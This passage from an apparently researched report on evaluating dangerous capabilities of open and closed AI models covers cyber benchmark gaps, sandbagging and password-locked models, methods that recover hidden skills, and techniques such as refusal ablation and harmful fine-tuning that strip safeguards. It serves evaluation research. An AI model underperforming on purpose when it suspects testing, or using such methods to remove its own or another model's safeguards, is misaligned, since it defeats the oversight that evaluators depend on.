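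Refusals don't explain the gap either, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The Decoder links the weak result to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had "distilled" Anthropic's technology, meaning it had trained its model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, K3 might have learned less about hacking than about other subjects, because Anthropic's public models refuse much offensive work. That would be a real weakness in K3, and it would produce a negative residual in the trend model even if no one had misreported anything.

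A smaller discrepancy gives some idea of how repeatable these scores are. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21.4% in CAISI's assessment earlier that month, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The agencies don't explain the difference, which could come from a different configuration or partly from chance. The difference is about 0.15 in log-odds, or half a month at the illustrative rate.

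UK AISI and CAISI also placed K3 on their aggregate cyber scale using only ExploitBench, whereas they estimated the other models' positions from several kinds of cyber task. They gave K3 a wider confidence interval because they had less data on it, but the wider interval can't account for the possibility that K3 is unusually good or bad at building exploits compared with other kinds of hacking.

In CAISI's November 2025 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, beat gpt-oss by about eight points on the cyber benchmark CVE-Bench but lost to it by nearly ten on another, Cybench. If CAISI had based an aggregate on only one of these tests, its choice of test would have determined which model ranked higher.

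### Tests with the released weights and newer models

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released K3's weights. AISI had said it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. The agencies updated the joint assessment on 12 August, but it still relies on the preliminary selection of tests.

Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2 had solved none. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models look for flaws in real software. These results agree with the governments' ordering, which puts K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models. Irregular says that closed models first solved CyScenarioBench challenges in early 2026. K3 followed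 within months, which is broadly in line with AISI's estimated lag.

Irregular found K3 particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack, which is a different skill from the exploit development that determined K3's place on the governments' scale. But Irregular doesn't describe its elicitation, so readers can't tell how much its results depend on having the weights. Few outside groups could afford to fine-tune K3, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

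For GLM-5.3, Z.ai has supplied the developer-reported scores that CAISI lacked in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on both CyberGym and ExploitBench, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. An evaluator with the weights can now try to reproduce a developer's score on an agentic cyber test. If the evaluator's score is lower, its own scaffold is the first thing to check.

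Some commercial tests from November 2026 show much smaller gaps than the governments found. The Israeli company A Security had several models search purpose-built web applications for planted flaws, using the same four-agent system for all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run (13 of 14), while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86% (12 of 14). A lead of one flaw is not good evidence that DeepSeek's model is better. A Security used commercial closed models, presumably with their normal safeguards, so any mismatch in the comparison probably favours the open models.

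The evaluation company Vals used a closed model with special access. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, gives average scores on two simulated networks of 73% for a DeepSeek model and 81% for Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model open only to trusted partners. The difference is about 0.45 in log-odds, or a month and a half at the illustrative rate. A moderate difference in elicitation could explain all of it. K3's gap on ExploitBench was about four times as large.

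Harder tests may separate the models more. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It failed every time on Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network that AISI reported on in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

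AISI had also disabled the closed models' safeguards for this test, and a fault in the simulated network's router made the start easier than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve on these results, so the scores are not an upper limit on what even the closed models can do. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. A fair test of an open model on Zero Energy would need to reproduce the router fault, allow a similar budget and report any fine-tuning separately.

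## Experiments that measure what access to the weights adds

The comparisons so far don't measure how much higher each model would have scored with stronger elicitation. Researchers can measure this on a model whose true capability they already know. Some train an open-weight model to hide a skill, then test how much of the skill each elicitation method recovers. Others test the same model with and without its safeguards. These experiments require access to the weights, so the results come from open models, many of them small.

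### Password-locked models

A password-locked model performs well on a task only if the prompt contains a particular string. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) proposed using such models to score elicitation methods. One of their worries was that a developer might hide a model's capabilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

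To build one, they fine-tuned a capable model on two sets of examples. In one set, the prompts contained the password and the answers were good. In the other, the password was missing and the answers came from a much weaker model. A coding model with seven billion parameters, for instance, learned to write code as badly as a model with one billion unless it saw the password. The experimenters know the score with the password and the score without it, so they can calculate what a method has achieved:

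share of the gap recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) ÷ (score with password − score without password).

If a model scores 90% with the password and 10% without it, a method that raises the score to 86% without using the password has recovered 95% of the gap.

Supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, and even skills that the researchers had locked with a different password.

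The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but never reached its own full ability, however many demonstrations it saw. Reinforcement learning could often make up for a lack of good demonstrations, provided that the model's first attempts weren't too poor. It can only reward good answers that the model produces, so it may miss a skill that never shows up in them. This could matter for the most dangerous capabilities, where the model may outperform any human who could write the demonstrations.

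*The Elicitation Game*, by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, gave a wider comparison of methods in 2025. According to later researchers' summary of its results, prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden capabilities on multiple-choice questions, only fine-tuning did so on code generation, and activation steering failed on both. Activation steering changes the numbers passing through the network as it runs (its activations), usually by adding a fixed amount to them.

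### Editing the model's internal state

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because earlier researchers added to the activations instead of setting them to the right value. Their method first runs the locked model with and without the password and records the activations. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, along which the locked and unlocked states differ. Let t be the model's average position along v when it is unlocked. The method then runs the model without the password and replaces each set of activations h, in a few chosen layers, with

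h − (h·v)v + t·v.

This edit replaces the model's current position along v with the unlocked one. In the smallest model tested, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy hardly changed until the edit had covered about 61% of that distance, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of it, which explains why partial edits tend to fail.

Reference-grafting recovered 94–101% of the gap on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. Each test had only 100 questions, so shares above 100% are noise. Grafting recovered 94% and 99% on two of the locked models that *The Elicitation Game* released, but only 44% on a third. It worked on code generation for three specialised coding models, but recovered only 39% for a general-purpose one.

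Grafting's tie with fine-tuning is of limited use to an outside evaluator. Grafting needs a few recordings of the model performing honestly, and in these experiments those were made using the password. Two pairs of recordings were enough, but an evaluator who had the password would not need grafting. Fine-tuning needs correct answers but not the password. A version of grafting that did not use the password recovered only about 28% in a check on one small model.

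*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers measured which heads' outputs vary together, and found that heads within a group become less connected when a model underperforms on purpose. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections, or trained a small adjustment to them. For locked models, they obtained their example of honest behaviour with a prefill, which starts the model's reply with a few words that commit it to giving the correct answer.

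They also tested four open models that had no lock but were told to do badly. The table gives approximate accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Told to do badly | Best result from prompts or prefill | Best result from ordinary fine-tuning | Trained adjustment to selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 25% | 28% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 64% | 55% | 64% |
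| gpt-oss-20b | 49% | 48% | 57% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15% | 22% | 58% | 63% |

Fine-tuning added 30 points or more on Mistral and Llama, about nine on gpt-oss, and nothing on Qwen. On Qwen, five worked examples in the prompt scored nine points higher than fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning results varied so much between runs that this gap may be chance. Even if it is, no single figure for the value of training access would fit all four models.

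### What access each method needs

The next table lists the methods by the access they require. Le and colleagues report the share of the gap recovered, while Niyigaba and colleagues report plain accuracy on two locked Mistral models, so the last two columns cannot be compared.

| Method | Access needed | Share of the gap, eleven locked models | Accuracy, two locked Mistral models |
|---|---|---|---|
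| Five worked examples in the prompt | Queries | Not tested | 58% and 51% |
| Prefill | Queries, if the API lets users start the reply | Not tested | 57% and 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Hosted fine-tuning or weights | 90–103% | 28% and 18% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of a small add-on (LoRA) | Hosted fine-tuning or weights | Not listed separately | 39% and 21% |
| Random noise added to the weights | Weights | 0–3% | 16% and 16% |
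| Position along v set to zero | Weights and examples of honest behaviour | 6–101% | Not tested |
| Reference-grafting | Weights and examples of honest behaviour | 94–101% | Not tested |
| Trained adjustment to selected heads | Weights | Not tested | 52% and 52% |

Neither group tested reinforcement learning as an elicitation method. It requires either the weights or a hosted service that offers it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it recovered most of the hidden performance when the starting answers were good enough.

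The fine-tuning results differ sharply between the two columns, most likely because of the amount of training data. In their main comparison, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. If the Mistral runs were equally short of data, the low scores reflect a weak attempt at fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model in a comparison has therefore not necessarily had the stronger elicitation. On both Mistral models, a tester who could only send queries would have got a higher score than one who had the weights and fine-tuned them badly.

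With enough examples, fine-tuning recovers about as much hidden capability as the methods that work on a model's internals. Someone else can run the training, so the tester doesn't need to hold the weights. For this kind of hidden capability, the developer of a closed model could therefore in principle give outsiders most of the benefit of open weights without releasing the weights.

### Whether retraining predicts what prompts will find

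Someone testing a closed model through its API can search for a prompt that brings out a dangerous capability, but can't rule out that a better prompt exists. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether testers can predict what a better prompt could achieve if they change the model itself.

Researchers used eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved each model at eight stages and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each one with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, which included fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights and altering activations. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing yields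 25%, for the original model and four of the unlearning methods.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the rerouted model knew almost nothing about dangerous biology, but fine-tuning restored most of what the original model knew. No fine-tuning run used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but its training had left the model barely able to write fluently, so its resistance is of little use.

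On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that the designers of the defences had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuned score is therefore a fairly safe estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit, since the new prompt attack did better on five models.

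Tampering was less useful for predicting exactly how well prompts would do. When the researchers used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompting, the correlation was 0.77 with prompt attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering included, a modest gain. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because most are successive snapshots of one small model trained with eight different methods. In a parallel experiment on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them, fine-tuning was again stronger than prompting. Nine models were too few to show whether the results of one predicted the results of the other.

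The first row of the table shows the original model, in which nothing had been suppressed. Tampering raised its score by one point, while prompts raised it by five. In this experiment, access to the weights raised scores substantially only when training had hidden the knowledge. An analyst who wants to know how much fine-tuning would raise a closed model's score therefore needs to know what its developer trained it to withhold.

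### The gap between safeguarded and stripped models

Most released models have refusal training instead of a lock or unlearning, and that is the case *The Safety Gap Toolkit* covers. The toolkit, from FAR.AI, measures two things. One is accuracy on WMDP, whose questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them. The other is compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answers. Multiplying them gives a rough measure of what a malicious user could get:

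effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is the value of this product after someone removes the safeguards, minus its value before. FAR.AI removed them in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by refusal ablation. Refusal ablation involves no training. It finds the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and edits the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction.

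The gaps below follow from the published biology results for fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.65 |
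| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51%, 45% | 74%, 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75%, 75% | 43%, 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84%, 84% | 21%, 92% | 0.60 |

FAR.AI concludes that the gap widens as models get larger, which is broadly right, but it doesn't widen steadily. The 70B Llama has a smaller gap than the 8B one because it already complied with 18% of the requests when Meta released it. In the Qwen family, much of the widening comes from the larger models refusing more often before fine-tuning. The smallest Qwen model refused so rarely that fine-tuning had few refusals to remove and only damaged the model.

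Removing the safeguards greatly changed compliance but barely affected accuracy. For each WMDP question, the toolkit selects whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so even a model that is about to refuse yields an answer. If analysts scored every model this way, refusal training would contribute almost nothing to the residual. But they would need the output probabilities, which not every closed developer supplies, and the method doesn't work for tasks that require a long answer or a series of actions.

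Harmless training data weakened the safeguards too. After fine-tuning on 50 examples with only safe answers, including some explicit refusals, the 8B Llama complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests, up from almost none. A tester who fine-tunes an open model for another reason, such as teaching it an answer format, may therefore remove its refusals unintentionally.

Fine-tuning on the harmful examples also lowered the quality of the 8B model's answers to ordinary trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while refusal ablation lowered it only to 92%. The loss from fine-tuning was smaller in the largest models. A crude fine-tuning run can therefore lower a score on open-ended tasks even as it removes refusals, and a multiple-choice test would not reveal the damage.

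FAR.AI cautions that it tested only two model families, both with ordinary safeguards that were not designed to survive retraining. It also notes that multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless ones gives only a proxy for what the model could do for an attacker. The proxy is too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

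### Artificial locks and real models

A method that unlocks a password-locked model may not work as well on a model that underperforms for other reasons. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify models that another had trained to hide their abilities. The paper cautions that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. The exercise used only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed.

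Experiments by Le and colleagues give some support to this caution. They used reinforcement learning to train models to do badly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting undid this on multiple-choice questions. When the model wrote out its answer freely, in three of four runs no edit recovered the skill without damaging the writing. The direction that undid one kind of sandbagging was also of little or no use against another kind, so an evaluator can't train a model to sandbag, find the direction that restores its skill, and rely on that direction for a model that sandbags differently.

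Artificial locks can also be harder to open. *The Elicitation Game* included "circuit-broken" models, whose extra training scrambles their internal processing when the password is missing. On a small model of this type, Le and colleagues recovered nothing by grafting and at most 19% by fine-tuning. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned a different circuit-broken model to 55–58% accuracy, higher than they reached on the same model with a plain lock. The difficulty evidently depends on details of the lock and the training run that nobody yet understands well.

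Circuit-broken models also show how a multiple-choice test can exaggerate success. Le and colleagues tried grafting on a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*. It seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the answer letter, but the model's text was often gibberish, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

A more basic difficulty is that the experimenter decides how large the gap is. In the eleven models that Le and colleagues locked, it ranged from 77 to 98 percentage points. Recovering 95% of such a gap shows that a method is good at undoing locks, but not how many points a normally trained closed model is missing, which might be two or twenty. Nobody can therefore simply insert these percentages into the residual formula as an elicitation gain. Greenblatt and colleagues built artificial cases partly because researchers knew of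 few natural ones.

### Revealing a skill and teaching one

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they count a prompt as reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Training data can also supply a capability, and then a higher score after training doesn't mean the original model had it.

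There is little doubt that fine-tuning a locked model recovers an existing skill, because the researchers locked that skill themselves. With an ordinary model, they have to infer whether fine-tuning recovered the skill or taught it, and the best evidence is how quickly accuracy recovers. Che and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models on biology papers, so they could have been teaching the subject again. But a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods, and so little text can't have taught that much biology. For the best model from each method, no attack pushed accuracy above 71%, about the original model's starting accuracy, which is consistent with training that restored old knowledge and added none. The stable WMDP scores in the FAR.AI experiments also support this explanation, as does the fact that much of gpt-oss's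 biology gain came from removing refusals.

Long fine-tuning runs are more likely than short ones to teach a model new skills instead of just eliciting those it already has. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs can also pass on some of that model's skill, and the new score then partly reflects the stronger model's ability.

A trend model has to treat revealed and taught skill differently, because revealed skill was already in the released model, while taught skill depends on the tester's data and budget. If the calibration scores include much taught skill, a closed model may fall below the trend line even if outsiders have elicited everything it could do at release.

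## What hosted fine-tuning of closed models allows an evaluator to do

Hosted fine-tuning lets a tester train a closed model without holding its weights. Providers designed it as a commercial product for companies that want, say, a support chatbot with a consistent tone. Its limits matter much more to someone measuring dangerous capabilities than to these companies. OpenAI is withdrawing its service and has already closed it to new customers.

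### How a job runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a closed model could find errors in laboratory protocols if someone trained it to. The evaluator could run a supervised fine-tuning job, which has five steps.

1. Upload. The evaluator writes a file of examples, each pairing a faulty protocol with an expert's correction. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends 100 to 500.
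2. Screening. The provider's software checks the file for harmful content. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, rejects a file that fails and tells the customer which types of harm it found.
3. Training. The provider trains a copy of the model on its own servers. The evaluator chooses the starting model and a few settings, and gets back a training log and a name for the tuned model, but not its parameters.
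4. Checks on the result. OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm, including advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model for the same purpose.
5. Queries. If the model passes, the evaluator sends it the test questions through the ordinary API and compares its score with the untuned model's.

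A reinforcement-learning job needs a grader instead of expert answers. In the protocol example, the grader could give 1 point for identifying the error and 0 for anything else. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service draws several answers to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It repeats this until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

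### What providers still offer

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it. In July it shut out former users who hadn't queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's examples of supervised training use the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and every model tuned from it on 14 January 2027, so a GPT-4.1 model tuned just before the January deadline would be usable for little more than a week.

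OpenAI offered reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions, which apparently leaves even existing customers with no model to train this way. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI will not add new models to its fine-tuning service, so evaluators can't use it to tune the GPT-6 models that OpenAI now recommends.

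Microsoft still lets customers fine-tune some of OpenAI's models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) extended supervised fine-tuning of those two 2024 models, but only for current customers. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini as generally available in May 2026 and GPT-5 as a private preview. At the end of that month, Microsoft announced "gated" general availability for GPT-5, which means customers still need approval. GPT-5 is well behind OpenAI's current models.

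Google has the broadest service. In November 2026, Google Cloud offered supervised training, reinforcement learning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers for its Gemini models. Its examples of supervised training use Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is older than Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models in A Security's November tests. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* also names Gemini 3.5 Flash, though customers need a beta version of the API for reinforcement learning. Some customers may have fewer options. In *Allowlist request*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that only Gemini 2.5 models appeared as tunable in their account and asked for permission to tune a 3.1 model.

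It is unclear whether an evaluator could fine-tune any current version of Anthropic's Claude. Tessl writes that companies can still fine-tune Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, but doesn't say which version.

### Six differences from training downloaded weights

The table compares what a tester can do through hosted fine-tuning with what the same tester could do with a model's weights. Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the number of passes over the data.

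| | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights | Effect on the closed model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted data | Only data that passes screening | Any | Too low, especially on openly dangerous tasks |
| Training objective | Imitation, preferences or the provider's form of reinforcement learning | Any, including rewards for long tasks with tools | Too low, especially on agentic tasks |
| Hyperparameters | A few | All | Slightly too low, or no effect |
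| Amount of training | Within the service's caps | As much as the tester can afford | Too low if the skill needs long training |
| Model version | Mostly older or smaller models | Any released version | Too low if taken as the newest model's score |
| Remaining filters | The provider's checks and account controls | None, unless the tester adds them | Too low, or missing |

Competent hosted fine-tuning will usually raise a closed model's score above what prompting alone achieves. But limits on the data, training objective and amount of training can each keep that score below what the same tester could have reached with the weights, as can any remaining filters. A closed model would therefore still tend to have a negative residual when compared with open models that testers fine-tuned without these limits.

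The restriction on data probably matters most. The screening might well accept a set of faulty protocols from ordinary laboratory work, but it would probably reject examples of a model complying with dangerous requests. A model trained on such examples would probably also fail the later check for advice on illegal acts. Hosted fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to obtain a helpful-only model. Removing refusals was one of the two steps that accounted for most of gpt-oss's gain in biology, so an evaluator limited to hosted fine-tuning could miss much of a similar gain in a closed model.

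The training objective is more of a problem for cyber tests. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a researcher's account of the service for o4-mini, reports that the API supported only single-turn interactions, in which the model answers once and gets a score. A model trained this way can't practise running a command, reading the error and trying again. Many of gpt-oss's failures on hacking challenges were in this kind of extended work.

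Google's reinforcement learning allows more elaborate scoring. A customer can combine up to 16 reward functions, some of which run code or send the answer to the customer's own server. But Google describes the process as scoring candidate answers to a prompt, so it may have the same difficulty with long tasks.

Supervised training on Google's service can also make a reasoning model reason less. In its documentation for the Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud explained that this training leaves out the model's thinking process, and advised customers to turn thinking off or down afterwards. Following that advice could lower the score on a test that rewards long reasoning, and an evaluator might then conclude that the training had elicited no additional capability. For comparison, the evaluator should run the untuned model twice, once at the same thinking setting and once with full reasoning.

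### Small adapters and short runs

Google and Microsoft don't retrain all of a model's parameters. They train a small add-on, usually a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation). If the parameters in one part of the network form a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only B and A, which together contain r(d + k) numbers, and leaves W alone. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 capped the adapter size, which presumably means r, at 16 for Flash and 8 for the larger Pro.

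Google offers customers both full fine-tuning and LoRA for open models such as Llama, and rates full fine-tuning higher in potential quality in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. For elicitation, being limited to LoRA may matter little. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned two locked Mistral models on very few examples, LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning. LoRA's small adapter is more likely to be a limitation when the training has to teach a new skill.

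The caps on training are generous for most evaluators. OpenAI allowed 50,000 examples in a reinforcement-learning job, and Google allowed ten million text examples in a supervised one. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement-learning job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it. Che and colleagues restored most of the suppressed knowledge in several models with at most 16 training steps. The caps are a more serious problem for estimating the worst case, because an attacker with a seven-figure budget, like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, could spend at least 200 times the $5,000 at which Microsoft pauses a job.

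### Older models and remaining controls

An evaluator who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 gets an unbiased score for that model but learns little about GPT-6. Adding GPT-4.1's gain from fine-tuning to GPT-6's untuned score would assume that fine-tuning helps both models equally, but the benefit may change with capability, and GPT-6 has had different safety training.

The provider can still cut off an evaluator's access after training, because the evaluator queries the tuned model through the provider's API. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's key after the WMDP runs. The provider's check on the finished model can also distort results. The versions most willing to help with dangerous requests are the most likely to fail that check, so the tuned models that reach testing will tend to be those that still refuse.

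These limits make a high score more informative than a low one. In the earlier example of an honest developer, if hosted fine-tuning increased the closed model's elicitation gain from 0.2 to 0.5, the model's score would rise from 64.6% to 71.1% and its residual would shrink from −0.6 to −0.3. The limits of the service could easily explain the remaining −0.3.

If the developer had published 64.6%, an outsider with weaker means would have beaten its figure by 6.5 points. That would be a good reason to ask how the developer tested the model, but it wouldn't prove misreporting. The developer may never have run a stronger test, or the outsider's examples may have taught the model something new.

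### The missing published case

No outside body appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation in which it fine-tuned a closed model by agreement with the developer. There is therefore no independent measurement of how much such training adds to a frontier closed model's score.

The closest example of an outside evaluator using fine-tuning to assess a closed model is METR's review of the gpt-oss study, for which METR saw preliminary results from a fine-tuned o4-mini. But OpenAI did that training itself and left the results out of the published study. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends that outside evaluators compare a model before and after fine-tuning, mainly to see whether fine-tuning weakens its safety. The same comparison could measure a gain in capability, but the paper doesn't report anyone using it on a closed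 model.

### Why a null result is ambiguous

If an evaluator fine-tunes a closed model and its score doesn't change, the model may have no hidden skill, or the training may have been too weak to bring it out. The more likely the training was to bring out a hidden skill, the more reassuring the result is.

Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that the model has a hidden skill, and w the probability that the training would reveal it if it were there. If training never produces a false gain, then after a null result

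probability of a hidden skill = p(1 − w) ÷ [p(1 − w) + 1 − p].

An evaluator who starts with a 50% estimate (p) that a model has a hidden skill can lower it to 9% if training with a 90% chance (w) of revealing such a skill finds nothing. If w is only 30%, the same result lowers the estimate only to 41%. An evaluator can estimate w by trying the same restricted training on an open model with a known hidden skill.

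Too little data is one likely reason for a low w. OpenAI advises customers to rethink the task or prompt if 50 good examples make no difference. That is sensible for a business, but Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to elicit hidden skill on multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who stopped at 50 could easily get a null result from a model capable of answering correctly.

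Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. OpenAI warns that it can't improve a model that never succeeds at a task, and a model that always refuses will never succeed. Partial refusal also weakens the training. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the tasks it attempts but refuses 90% of the time. It then succeeds on 1% of tries. If the service samples eight independent answers per prompt, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%, so only about 15 of 200 prompts would produce a correct answer to learn from in each pass. A model that never refuses but can solve only 1% of tasks could produce the same results.

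If a model's dangerous-capability score stays flat after fine-tuning, the training log can help the evaluator narrow down the cause. OpenAI's reinforcement-learning service reports the average reward on the training prompts and on a separate validation set. If both rise, the model learned the training task but didn't carry that learning over to the test. If neither rises, the training failed, and the flat test score is very little evidence that the model lacks the skill.

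## What developers grant to outside testers, and what rules ask of them

A developer can lift the limits on its public services for a tester it trusts by supplying a helpful-only model, switching off filters, showing the model's hidden reasoning, or accepting training data that its commercial service would reject. The more of these limits it lifts, the closer outsiders can come to eliciting its model's capabilities as fully as they can an open-weight model's. In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly helped testers get past refusals and filters, and rarely let them train a model.

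### What the UK's institute asked for

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it needs developers to provide a helpful-only model, safeguards that can be switched on and off, fine-tuning access, and regular technical discussions with the staff who know the model best. Those staff can explain which elicitation techniques worked for them and share internal results, which AISI can use to check its own set-up. CAISI had no such results to check against when it ran its cyber tests on GLM-5.2.

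AISI also needs time for its tests, which it sorts into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. The middle tier adds manual elicitation tailored to the model and takes another one to two weeks. The deepest tier, with full expert probing and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks. A tester with only a few days can collect many scores but can't search hard for the best way to elicit each capability, and AISI has low confidence that the automated tier finds a model's most advanced capabilities.

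Testers can gain time by testing a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. AISI calls the definition of "similar" an open scientific question. Someone who checks a published score against a proxy's score may also find a mismatch because the two models differ.

Lastly, AISI asked for guarantees that the developer won't log its tests. A developer that keeps the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the next model's score too high.

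### What testers received

Outside testers had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. AISI was one of these testers, and by its own timetable that was enough time for automated tests and perhaps some tailored elicitation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can work on it for as long as they like, so the time limit itself makes elicitation unequal.

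According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives testers models that are meant for the public or ready for production. It grants more access when it thinks an evaluation needs it. Testers in cybersecurity and biology have had versions with and without safety measures, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also invited biologists to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model.

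That account of what testers get does not include fine-tuning. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI did the training itself and asked outsiders to review the method, explaining that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such an experiment. That is a good reason not to expect METR or SecureBio to repeat an attack with a seven-figure budget, but a weaker reason to refuse testers short fine-tuning runs like those that worked for Che and colleagues.

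The most detailed recent record is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026. The table shows what three of the outside testers received.

| Tester | Subject | Version of Astra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Ordinary pre-release version, helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards; filters off for capability tests | Not given |
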